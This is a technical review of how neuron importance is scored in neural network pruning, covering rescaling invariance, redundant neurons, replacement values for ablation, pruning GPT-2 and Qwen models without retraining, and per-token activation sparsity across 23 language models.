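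In the example, A scores 0.1 and B scores 2, which is the right order. But the formula now leaves out the incoming weights. If A's incoming weights were both 300, A would add 60 to the output but still score 0.1. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation, where a neuron raises the output along one path and lowers it by the same amount along another.

Yu and colleagues halved the number of neurons and filters in several image classifiers. Their method lost less accuracy than random pruning, both before and after retraining. Ranking the last layer by weight magnitude instead gave worse results than their method, but still better than random pruning. They also measured how often the pruned network gives the same top answer as the original, known as fidelity, which is rare in this literature. After retraining, a pruned version of the network AlexNet matched the original on 85.9% of images.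 They don't say how often two separately trained copies of AlexNet agree, so it is hard to tell whether 85.9% is high.

### The spectral score

Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, scores a neuron by its relationship to the other neurons in its layer. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the network on sample inputs and record each neuron's value before and after its activation function. Rescale each neuron's values to a standard average and spread.
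2. Build a graph in which each neuron has links to the neurons whose values before the activation function are most like its own, with more weight on links between closer matches. Build a second graph in the same way from the values after the activation function.
3. Find the patterns on which the two graphs differ most. A pattern assigns a number to every neuron, and its variation on a graph is the sum, over all links, of the link's weight times the squared difference between the two neurons' numbers. Wang looks for patterns $x$ that vary a lot on the first graph and little on the second, which means maximising

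$$R(x) = \frac{x^\top L_{\text{in}}\,x}{x^\top L_{\text{out}}\,x}$$

   where $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ are matrices (the graph Laplacians) that compute the variation on each graph.
4. Use the top few patterns as coordinates for the neurons. A neuron's score is its average squared distance from its neighbours in the first graph.

Roughly, a neuron scores highly if it resembles its neighbours before the activation function but not after it. Wang treats low-scoring neurons as redundant, removes a few at a time and recomputes the scores after each round.

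To test the score, Wang switched off small groups of units in LeNet-5, a classifier of handwritten digits, without retraining. High-scoring groups cost 0.719 percentage points more accuracy on average than low-scoring ones. The difference is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain it. Wang then pruned a range of networks and retrained each one at the end:

| Network and task | Parameters removed | Score before | Score after |
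|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 53.3% | 93.34% | 94.09% |
| AlexNet, small photographs | 58.6% | 68.60% | 71.69% |
| BERT-base, sentiment of a sentence | 27.1% | 87.39% | 85.89% |
| BERT-base, grammatical acceptability | 24.9% | 0.559 | 0.396 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, sentiment | 52.9% | 93.00% | 87.73% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sentiment | 43.5% | 91.86% | 82.34% |

(The grammar task uses a correlation coefficient, for which 1 is perfect. In the language models, the pruned units included attention heads as well as neurons.)

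The gains in the first two rows may come from extra training. LeNet-5 had one pass through its data before pruning and one after, while AlexNet had five before and five after. Wang also reports no comparison with random selection or connection strength, so the table can't show that the spectral score chose better neurons than a simpler method would. This is a serious gap because Asiaee found that, after retraining, randomly pruned versions of an image transformer did as well as those pruned by other methods, a result discussed in a later section.

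The formula also doesn't account for a neuron's outgoing weights, because neither graph depends on them. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output but could still have the highest score in its layer.

### The same function with a different ranking

If we multiply B's incoming weights by 10, to 5 and 5, and divide its outgoing weight by 10, to 0.2, its activation rises from 1 to 10 and it still adds 2 to the output. B's contribution stays the same for every other input too, because multiplying the input to a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by that number. The network computes the same function, but B's incoming strength is now 10, so it ranks above A.

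| Score | A | B | B after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming strength | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Activation | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Importance passed back from the output | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Incoming length × outgoing weight | 0.42 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Weight × activation | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.23 | 2.56 | 2.56 |

In the first two rows, the order of A and B depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The third row keeps its order here but would reverse it if the factor were above 20. The last three rows don't change. As Kim (2026) explains in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, making a weight $c$ times larger in this way makes its gradient $c$ times smaller. Their product stays the same, so the gradient estimate does too. The spectral score is stable because it first puts every neuron on a standard scale.

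Asiaee tested the problem on trained image classifiers by multiplying each unit in the last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, adjusting the outgoing weights to compensate, and choosing the top half of the units again. For each score, Asiaee divided the number of units chosen both times by the number chosen at least once. Two random halves would give about 0.33. In the smaller network, ranking by weight magnitude gave 0.36 and ranking by variance gave 0.35, so the two selections overlapped barely more than random ones would. Asiaee's own score, variance times squared outgoing weights, gave exactly 1.

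Ordinary training probably doesn't produce differences in scale as large as these, so the test doesn't show how often connection strength picks the wrong neurons in practice. Two results suggest that the harm is often small. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) scored individual weights in a way that rescaling can't affect, but only matched the accuracy of pruning by weight size on a standard image classifier. Asiaee also copied some activations from one input into the processing of another and checked whether the reduced and original networks then gave the same answer. With half the units kept and no artificial rescaling, they agreed 67.5% of the time under Asiaee's score and 66.6% under variance alone, a difference that could be due to chance. After the strongest rescaling, the gap grew to 13 percentage points.

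A simple correction for connection strength is to rescale each neuron before ranking so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length. Kim does this with whole matrices to make training more stable. Applied to single neurons, it changes A's incoming weights to about 0.46 each and B's to about 0.84 each, whichever version of B one starts from. Incoming strength then ranks B first.

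Rescaling does affect what happens when training resumes. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a language model with 123.8 million parameters. The loss barely changed when training restarted, but after further training the model's perplexity was 3.78 higher than an unscaled copy's. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore recover differently from pruning, even if they kept the same neurons.

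### Which networks allow rescaling

The trick works exactly for ReLU but doesn't work for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, because multiplying GELU's input by ten doesn't multiply its output by ten.

Many language models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, which computes

$$W_2\big[\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x)\big]$$

Each neuron has two rows of incoming weights, one in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and one in $W_{\text{up}}$. Its activation is the product of the two results, after the nonlinear Swish function is applied to the first. The second result stays linear, so multiplying a neuron's row in $W_{\text{up}}$ by 10 and dividing its column in $W_2$ by 10 makes its activation ten times larger but leaves the output unchanged. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) confirms that each neuron can have its own factor and that the gate's weights can't be rescaled in this way. Ranking neurons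 by activation size alone is therefore as arbitrary in these models as ranking them by incoming strength.

The gated recurrent units in Baan and colleagues' network don't have this problem, because their activation functions, tanh and the sigmoid, level off. Multiplying an input of 0.1 by ten makes the output of tanh 7.6 times larger, while multiplying an input of 1 by ten makes it only 1.3 times larger, so no single change to the outgoing weights can compensate for both. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) makes the same point about both functions. Multiplying all of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights by −1 does leave the network's output unchanged, but it doesn't affect scores that use absolute values.

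Connection strength can still mislead in such a network for other reasons. Once a tanh neuron has levelled off, stronger weights barely change its output. An input of 3 gives 0.995, and an input of 6 gives 0.99999. Strong weights can also hold a neuron's update gate near zero, so that new input barely affects the neuron's state.

### Redundant neurons

All these scores rate neurons one at a time, so they can underrate neurons that do the same job. Suppose ten copies replace neuron B, each with B's incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 0.2. Together they still add 2 to the output, but each adds 0.2. Neuron A, which adds 0.6, now ranks above every copy by weight times activation and by the gradient estimate, both of which had ranked B first. One copy could replace all ten if its outgoing weight rose to 2. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear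 Networks* (2026) calls a set of such copies a duplicate group.

Redundancy can also hide a neuron's importance completely. For example, a network might answer "yes" when its output is above 1, and have two identical neurons that each add 2 to an output that would otherwise be 0. Removing either one leaves an output of 2 and the same answer, so each looks useless when scored by its effect on accuracy, even though removing both lowers the output to 0 and changes the answer.

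The opposite error occurs in what *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* calls a zero group. If two identical neurons have outgoing weights of 5 and −5, their contributions always cancel. Removing both does no damage, but removing only one does great damage, so each looks important by ablation as well as by connection strength and by weight times activation.

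The usual remedy is to delete a few neurons, recompute the scores and repeat. In the "yes" example, the second neuron's score would rise sharply once the first was deleted. Molchanov and colleagues found that scores computed once at the start did much worse on ResNet-18 than scores they kept updating. When they removed 10,000 filters from ResNet-101 in one step, the error after retraining was 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when they removed them gradually. They suggest basing the number removed at each step on how correlated the neurons are, and they usually removed about 2% at a time.

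Rescoring filters after each removal seems to work nearly as well as searching every combination, at least for small cuts. Molchanov and colleagues tried every possible combination of filters to remove from one 16-filter layer. When they removed only a few, the best combination was not much better than repeatedly removing the single least damaging filter.

Interactions between neurons can nevertheless be strong. Asiaee examined the curvature of the loss, which determines how the effects of several removals combine, in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier. On average, 85% of the curvature came from interactions between different neurons, which scores for individual neurons can't include. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* accounts for redundancy by removing the neuron whose output can best be reproduced by a weighted sum of the other neurons' outputs, then adjusting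 the other neurons' weights to compensate. In the paper's experiments, this way of choosing neurons gave the best results throughout.

### Strong weights that do nothing useful

A weight can be large because the connection is useful or because of a compromise in how the model stores concepts. Language models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. As a result, strengthening one useful connection can accidentally strengthen others. Researchers call the useless or harmful ones interference weights. A 2025 Transformer Circuits Thread note from the AI company Anthropic suggested that analysing a model's weights as a whole may be possible only if researchers can ignore these weights.

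In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026), Anthropic's Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson identified interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They also measured how these weights affected the model's loss. They broke its MLP down into 4,096 features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and multiplied the model's matrices together to find the direct effect of each input token, position and feature on the others and on the output. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", which training can't set independently because they all pass through a space of only 256 dimensions.

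The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output is for "utions" instead. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight worsens any prediction it affects.

The researchers rate each weight on two scales. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's predictions. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on output token $j$, it is

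$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero for a token that the model already considers almost impossible. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000002 when its source has an activation of 1. A weight half as large, towards a token with a probability of 30%, has an effectiveness of 0.105.

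Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss after removing the weight, so it is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse. Measuring it takes a lot of text, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. The researchers used a billion tokens for each estimate in their random sample.

Among the weights from "IN", size was only weakly related to effectiveness. The weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones. When the weights were sorted by effectiveness, "utions" fell in the ranking and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". But large weights are not always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights went to pieces of Chinese characters and were very effective.

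Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss more at every level of pruning. Still, 47.6% of weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so removing interference did not reduce the model to a few strong connections.

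The Transformer Circuits Thread study examines connections between interpretable units in a very small model, and removing a virtual weight doesn't correspond to any change in the model's actual parameters. The study therefore doesn't directly measure how well connection strength ranks neurons. But a neuron's connection strength is a sum of weight sizes, so it counts a weight in full even if that weight's effect never reaches the output.

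## How much behaviour survives when neurons are removed without retraining?

Testing a network immediately after deleting neurons shows what the remaining neurons can do with their existing weights. Results vary widely. Baan and colleagues' guided networks scored only 12.4% on new compositions after losing 95% of their neurons, while some classifiers can lose most of the neurons in a layer with almost no effect on accuracy. The outcome depends on which neurons researchers remove, what value they substitute, and which behaviour they test.

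### Choosing between two names in GPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka chose a task for which GPT-2's internal workings were already well understood. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary" (the indirect object), not "John" (the subject). They tested 300 such sentences. Their main measure is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The intact model's average difference is 2.942, which makes the right name about 19 times as probable as the wrong one. Its accuracy is 94.8%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two names.

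The 26 attention heads behind this ability, out of 144 in GPT-2, work in stages. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads then reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Negative name movers counteract the copying, and backup name movers take over if the main ones fail. The circuit contains no MLP neurons, but its heads use activations that the MLP blocks help to produce.

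Faumi and Sumanathilaka made twelve pruned copies of GPT-2 without retraining any of them. From each copy they removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the neurons or the attention heads, choosing either the weakest or a random selection. They measured a neuron's strength by the length of its vector of incoming weights, and a head's by the size of its query weights, which help determine what it attends to. The table gives each copy's accuracy on the name task, followed by its perplexity on simple stories (11.5 for the intact model).

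| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest neurons | 17.7% / 74.6 | 33.7% / 262.3 | 42.2% / 18,934 |
| Random neurons | 35.6% / 102.1 | 38.2% / 300.5 | 47.9% / 1,126 |
| Weakest heads | 51.4% / 23.4 | 45.7% / 41.2 | 47.9% / 83.8 |
| Random heads | 36.4% / 140.1 | 31.0% / 140.7 | 41.6% / 538.4 |

Every copy lost the ability, and even the best did little better than chance. Removing the weakest 30% of neurons gave the worst result, an average score difference of −2.475, which makes the wrong name about 12 times as probable as the right one. That copy consistently ranked the wrong name higher, whereas a model that had only lost the ability would choose at random.

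All 26 heads were still in place, so the researchers calculated each type's contribution to the score difference. The name movers' contribution fell from +3.576 to −1.102, and the backups' from +0.427 to −0.511. These heads still copied a name, but usually the wrong one. One of the main name movers gave 65.0% of its attention to the subject and 5.1% to the indirect object.

Removing the weakest 50% of heads left the model close to guessing, because it deleted the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers. Removing random heads was more likely to mislead the model, because it deleted some of the earlier heads that the surviving name movers depend on.

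### Why one score isn't enough

The copy without its weakest 30% of neurons has lower perplexity than the copy without a random 30% of its heads, but it chooses the right name only half as often. Perplexity can even worsen while accuracy improves. As Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed more of the weakest neurons, perplexity rose from 74.6 to 18,934 and accuracy rose from 17.7% to 42.2%. The misleading signal had faded along with nearly everything else, so the model was closer to guessing and had not regained the ability.

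Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so a failure that affects only a few of them barely changes it. Suppose one token in 500 is a name of this kind, and its probability falls from 95% to 8% while nothing else changes. GPT-2's perplexity would rise from 11.54 to only about 11.60. In the actual experiment, perplexity rose more than sixfold, which showed that something was badly wrong, but not what it was or which copy was worse on this task.

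An accuracy of 17.7% on a choice between two names is clear evidence of systematic error, so Faumi and Sumanathilaka's further claim that accuracy does not separate uncertainty from systematic error seems too strong. However, measuring accuracy revealed the failure here only because the researchers already knew which task to test.

The same experiment on a second task used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. GPT-2 relies mainly on its MLP blocks for this. Removing the weakest 30% of neurons reduced its accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing the weakest 30% of heads reduced it only to 66.1%. So the same cut can damage two behaviours of one model to very different degrees, and we can learn little about one behaviour by testing the other.

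### Were the weakest neurons really the most important?

On both tasks, removing the 30% of neurons with the weakest connections did more harm than removing a random 30%. The gap was particularly large on the second task, where accuracy was 0.2% after removing the weakest neurons and 33.8% after removing random ones. If connection strength were a good guide to importance, removing the weakest neurons should have done less harm.

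This comparison should be read cautiously because Faumi and Sumanathilaka ranked the weakest neurons across the whole model but took random neurons in equal proportion from every layer. If some layers have smaller weights overall, the first method could have emptied those layers while the second left 70% of each intact. The damage seems to have been concentrated early in the network. The researchers measured how abnormal the pruned models' activations were with a sparse autoencoder, a tool trained to reconstruct the intact model's activations. At layer 1, its error rose from 0.44 to 155.87 after they removed the weakest neurons, but only to 0.69 after they removed random ones.

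The paper is also inconsistent about which neurons were removed. The method section describes removing the lowest-scoring neurons, but the damage is later attributed to losing the largest ones. If the later explanation is correct, the experiment removed the strongly connected neurons, and the heavy damage would support connection strength as a measure of importance. All the results also come from a single random seed. The study is good evidence that pruning neurons can reverse a behaviour, but weak evidence about which neurons to keep.

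A poor result after pruning also doesn't prove that a small set of neurons can't perform the task, because the ranking may have picked the wrong set. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) pruned small networks trained to add numbers modulo 31, and recorded how many neurons were left just before accuracy fell below 90% or 95%. In networks that spread the computation over many neurons, reassessing which neuron to remove at each step left far fewer neurons than removing them in order of outgoing weight size. The outgoing weights were all about the same size, so size was a poor guide to which neurons mattered. Similarly, Baan and colleagues' 12.4% applies only to the 26 neurons they chose in each part of the network, and another 26 might have done better.

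### What takes a removed neuron's place

GPT-2's neurons often have average activations well away from zero, so deleting them also removes a constant signal that later layers depend on. Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test replacing the neurons with their averages, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal came from losing information and how much from losing that signal.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama) compares several values for replacing a neuron's activation. These include zero, the neuron's mean activation, and activations taken from unrelated inputs, such as random characters or random pixels. The paper also tests replacing the activation with the neuron's most common value, which it calls "peak ablation". If a neuron's activation is 2 on nine inputs out of ten and 12 on the tenth, its mean is 3 but its most common value is 2. Replacing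 the activation with 2 leaves the network unchanged on nine of the inputs, while replacing it with 3 changes the activation on all ten.

They applied these replacements to a random half of the neurons inside the attention blocks of four models. These neurons are the numbers that a head passes to its output matrix, not MLP neurons. The table shows accuracy at predicting tokens, or at classifying images for ViT.

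| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 55.05% | 60.05% | 73.04% | 80.32% |
| Most common value | 44.54% | 51.30% | 52.55% | 47.72% |
| Mean | 42.39% | 49.71% | 51.10% | 48.65% |
| Zero | 41.77% | 48.03% | 48.69% | 48.65% |
| From an unrelated input (best version) | 29.90% | 27.01% | 24.83% | 39.29% |

In Mistral, setting the neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 12.0 percentage points, while setting them to their most common values lowered it by 8.8, about a quarter less. In ViT, the three constants gave no clearly different results. Replacing activations with those from unrelated inputs did by far the most harm, probably because it adds false information as well as removing true information. No constant was best in every case. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa, zero gave the highest accuracy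 of the three (11.2%) and the most common value the lowest (6.4%).

The best replacement value can also depend on how the network was trained. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that zero was better than the mean in image classifiers trained with dropout. This makes sense, since dropout sets random neurons to zero during training. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, the mean was sometimes better.

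Li and Janson's optimised constants avoided much more of the damage, but Li and Janson replaced only one component at a time. Constants that work well individually can work badly together, as Asiaee found when pruning the last MLP block of a small image transformer. One version of the method replaced each removed neuron with the constant estimated to do the least harm on its own. Before retraining, accuracy fell from 84.6% to between 71.6% and 76.1%, depending on how many neurons remained. A version using simple averages stayed above 83%. The two versions also removed different neurons, so the constants may not explain the whole gap. A third version, which predicted each removed neuron's activation from the surviving ones, scored below 5%.

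### Choosing neurons so that the rest need no retraining

Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Structure Function Search*, set out to find neurons that can go without any retraining of the pruned layers. They borrow the idea of functional connectivity from neuroscience, where it means that the activity of two brain regions tends to rise and fall together. Their method tries to preserve the corresponding relations between a classifier's output units:

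1. Run the trained network on many examples and record the activations of its output units, one for each class. For each class, separate the examples that the network gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. In each group, measure how similarly every pair of output units behaves.
3. Summarise these similarities with one number for each output unit, so that units that behave alike have similar numbers.
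4. Subtract the numbers for wrong answers from those for right answers, and find the few patterns that explain most of the differences across classes.
5. Score each neuron or filter in the earlier layers by how well its weights line up with these patterns, after adjusting the patterns for the output layer's average weights. Delete the units that score below a threshold, which can differ from layer to layer.

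The published formula for the last step is hard to apply as written because it multiplies lists of different lengths. In the handwritten-digit classifier, for example, a first-layer neuron has 784 incoming weights, but there are only ten output units.

At 70% sparsity, the digit classifier and a six-layer network that sorts photographs into ten classes lost no accuracy. A two-layer network lost 7.7 percentage points on the same photographs. On a harder set with 100 classes, three networks lost 3.6, 18.6 and 20.5 points. Illeperuma and colleagues compared their method with three others on the photographs, and theirs lost less accuracy in all but one case.

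However, the researchers retrained the output layer before measuring these figures. The pruned layers kept their weights, so the remaining neurons must still carry much of the necessary information. But the new output layer was trained to use their activations differently, so the results don't show that the original network would have performed as well with only those neurons.

Only the experiments on BERT, an older language model, include results without retraining. The intact model sorted news articles by topic with 94.54% accuracy. Illeperuma and colleagues then removed neurons from three of its twelve MLP blocks. With 70% of the neurons in those blocks removed, accuracy was 94.33% with their selection method and 94.17% with random selection. With 90% removed, it was 94.00% with their method, 93.78% with random selection and 94.20% when neurons were ranked by the sum of their absolute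 weights. The model evidently didn't need most of these neurons for the task, so accuracy on this task hardly distinguishes a good selection method from a bad one. Even the 90% cut removes less than a quarter of BERT's MLP neurons, because the other nine blocks are left intact.

Asiaee's image transformer gave a similar result. Before any retraining, accuracy stayed above 83% even when three quarters of the neurons in the last MLP block were removed at random. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total, so information can bypass a heavily pruned block.

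Illeperuma and colleagues also prove a simple condition under which an answer can't change. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its nearest rival, $B$ the length of the longest weight vector in the output layer, and $\varepsilon$ the distance that pruning moves the activations feeding into that layer. Each class's score can change by at most $B\varepsilon$, so the gap can shrink by at most $2B\varepsilon$. The answer therefore stays correct if

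$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{2B}$$

For example, if $B$ is 1 and the correct class leads by 4, any shift smaller than 2 leaves the predicted class unchanged. The condition holds however the neurons were chosen. It helps to explain why a network can still perform an easy classification task after losing many neurons, since the correct class usually has a large lead, and why close decisions tend to change first.

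### When a model has to write its answer

Generating text is a harder test than choosing a topic, because one wrong token can derail everything that follows. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed between 5% and 35% of the neurons in every MLP block of four Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or programming. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the model's own subject than on general questions and everyday conversation, and removed the lowest-scoring ones. These are the results before retraining:

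| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.47% | 84.00% | 85.37% | 62.80% |
| 10% | 92.19% | 82.11% | 79.27% | 45.12% |
| 20% | 85.67% | 68.92% | 65.85% | 32.93% |
| 30% | 68.69% | 47.38% | 51.22% | 19.51% |
| 35% | 57.85% | 22.37% | 43.29% | 6.71% |

(7B and 1.5B mean about 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.) The larger models kept more of their accuracy, and random pruning did worse at every level. But the accuracy scores don't reflect a major change in behaviour. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger maths model still got 68.7% of its answers right, but 99.7% of its outputs ended in endless repetition or failed to stop. Siam and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave it before the loop began, and by that measure the model kept most of its ability.

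The researchers also tried removing the highest-scoring neurons. Accuracy on mathematics, the model's own subject, had collapsed completely by the time about 10% were removed, but the model's answers to general questions and in conversation stayed relatively close to the original's. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons changed those general answers the most, so testing only mathematics would understate the effect of removing them.

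### Hidden changes in a network that still scores well

Asiaee found that removing neurons from a network that recognises handwritten digits barely changed its accuracy but greatly changed how it responded to altered activations. Asiaee replaced some of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer with their averages. Accuracy was 98.1% with 384 neurons left and 98.0% with 256. Asiaee then applied the activation-copying test described earlier, copying some of the surviving neurons' activations from one image to another. The reduced and original networks agreed in 95.2% of these tests with 384 neurons left, but in only 78.2% with 256.

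The neurons that pruning would remove still respond to the first image in the original network and can influence its answer, but they are constants in the reduced network. The disagreements between the two networks therefore show that those neurons affected the original's decisions. On ordinary images, the surviving neurons usually give the same answer on their own, which hides the effect of removing the others.

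Pruning can also remove a behaviour that the benchmark doesn't measure. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads that appeared redundant on a language benchmark. Performance on that benchmark held steady or improved, but the models reproduced far fewer passages memorised from their training data. This may be welcome for privacy or copyright, but it still means the pruned models behave less like the originals.

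Evidence is mixed on whether rare abilities suffer most. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to identify features, patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept, in three families of language model. After weight pruning, rarely active features survived much better than common ones, except where the pruning destroyed nearly everything. Neuron pruning may have different effects, and a feature's survival doesn't guarantee that the model still uses it correctly. A more direct test would measure the loss on rare tokens separately after pruning. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) does this for single neurons, switching them off to find those with an unusually large effect on the prediction of rare tokens.

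## Can a language model run on its most active neurons alone?

The experiments described so far removed the same neurons whatever the input. Researchers can also choose neurons separately for each token, keeping only the most active ones. Language models seem to tolerate much deeper cuts when neurons are chosen this way. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested in one model to zero, and its loss rose by 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Other models can need a much larger share of their neurons, though, and a 2.9% rise in loss may matter more than it sounds.

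### Choosing the neurons for each token

The model computes all the activations in a layer as usual. The researcher ranks them by absolute value, keeps the largest ones and sets the rest to zero. The next layer receives the altered result, and the researcher repeats this there. After doing this for every token of a long text, the researcher compares the model's loss with that of the intact model.

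Suppose a layer has ten neurons and keeps only the two most active for each token. Neurons 3 and 7 might stay on for one token, and neurons 1 and 9 for the next. After a few hundred tokens, each of the ten may have been in the top two at some point, so none is safe to delete and all ten have to stay in memory.

Running a language model on only its most active neurons doesn't make it much faster, because the model has to compute every neuron's activation before the neurons can be ranked. According to Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, computing the activations takes over two-thirds of the work in the kind of MLP block that most current models use, so even a very deep cut can save at most the remaining third. Faster methods predict which neurons will be weak, for instance with a small extra network,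 but Szatkowski and colleagues put the practical speed-up at only about 1.3 to 1.5 times.

Their own experiments used a rule that lets the number of kept neurons vary. It keeps the fewest activations whose absolute values add up to at least a share $p$ of the layer's total. With $p = 0.9$, the rule keeps the first two activations in a layer with 6, −3 and 1, but all three in a layer with 4, 3 and 3. This worked about as well in their tests as keeping a fixed number.

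### Gated neurons and mixture-of-experts layers

Most of these models use the SwiGLU neurons described earlier. With $g$ (the gate) and $u$ standing for a neuron's two weighted sums of its input, its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. Its lowest value is about −0.28. A neuron can therefore have a strong activation of either sign when the gate is open, but rarely when it is closed:

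| Gate $g$ | $u$ | Swish($g$) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

A negative activation subtracts the neuron's outgoing weights from the model's running total instead of adding them, which can be just as useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" this way. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd.

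A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a part of the network called the router picks a few experts, and the layer computes a weighted sum of their outputs, so a model can have many more parameters than it uses at once. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token. Models that aren't divided into experts are called dense.

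The router already selects experts for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Szatkowski and colleagues studied, it chooses 8 of 128, which switches off 94% of the experts before any neurons are ranked.

### The Goodfire result

Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 35 billion parameters, roughly 3 billion of them active per token. In each layer, the experts chosen by the router have a total of 4,096 neurons. Keeping only the strongest 320, or 7.8%, raised the loss by 2.9%.

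They left the shared expert untouched, however. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert counts too. This figure fits a shared expert of 512 neurons:

$$\frac{320 + 512}{4096 + 512} = \frac{832}{4608} \approx 18\%$$

The reply also reports a test in which the kept neurons are chosen from the shared neurons and all the others together. The model then needs 12% of its active neurons, or about 550 per layer on average, to stay within the same 2.9% rise. So many of the shared neurons can be dropped on a given token, but the model still needs more than the original 320. Goodfire's 7.8% is correct for the neurons in the chosen experts, but the 12% is a better estimate of how much of the model's MLP computation each token requires.

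Both percentages depend on the ranking method as well as the model. As explained earlier, activation size is an imperfect measure of importance, so the model might need fewer neurons under a better ranking. Replacing the weak activations with their averages instead of zero might also reduce the number needed.

Part of the Goodfire paper is headed "Restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", which suggests that the cut harmed the model's reasoning and that these activations help repair it. "Double-negative" presumably refers to the last row of the table above, where the gate and $u$ are both negative and their product is positive. These activations are usually small because Swish shrinks the gate's value, so a ranking by strength would tend to discard them. If they matter for reasoning, a weak activation can still be important.

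### The same test on 23 models

The Goodfire figure comes from a single model. To see how it changes with size and design, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons per token had to be kept in each of 23 open models for the same 2.9% rise in loss. The models, 17 dense and 6 mixtures of experts, ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Szatkowski and colleagues had found a similar trend using accuracy instead of loss. Larger models could generally lose a larger share of their activations while keeping 99% of their original accuracy.

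But the number of neurons needed per token rose in every family:

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

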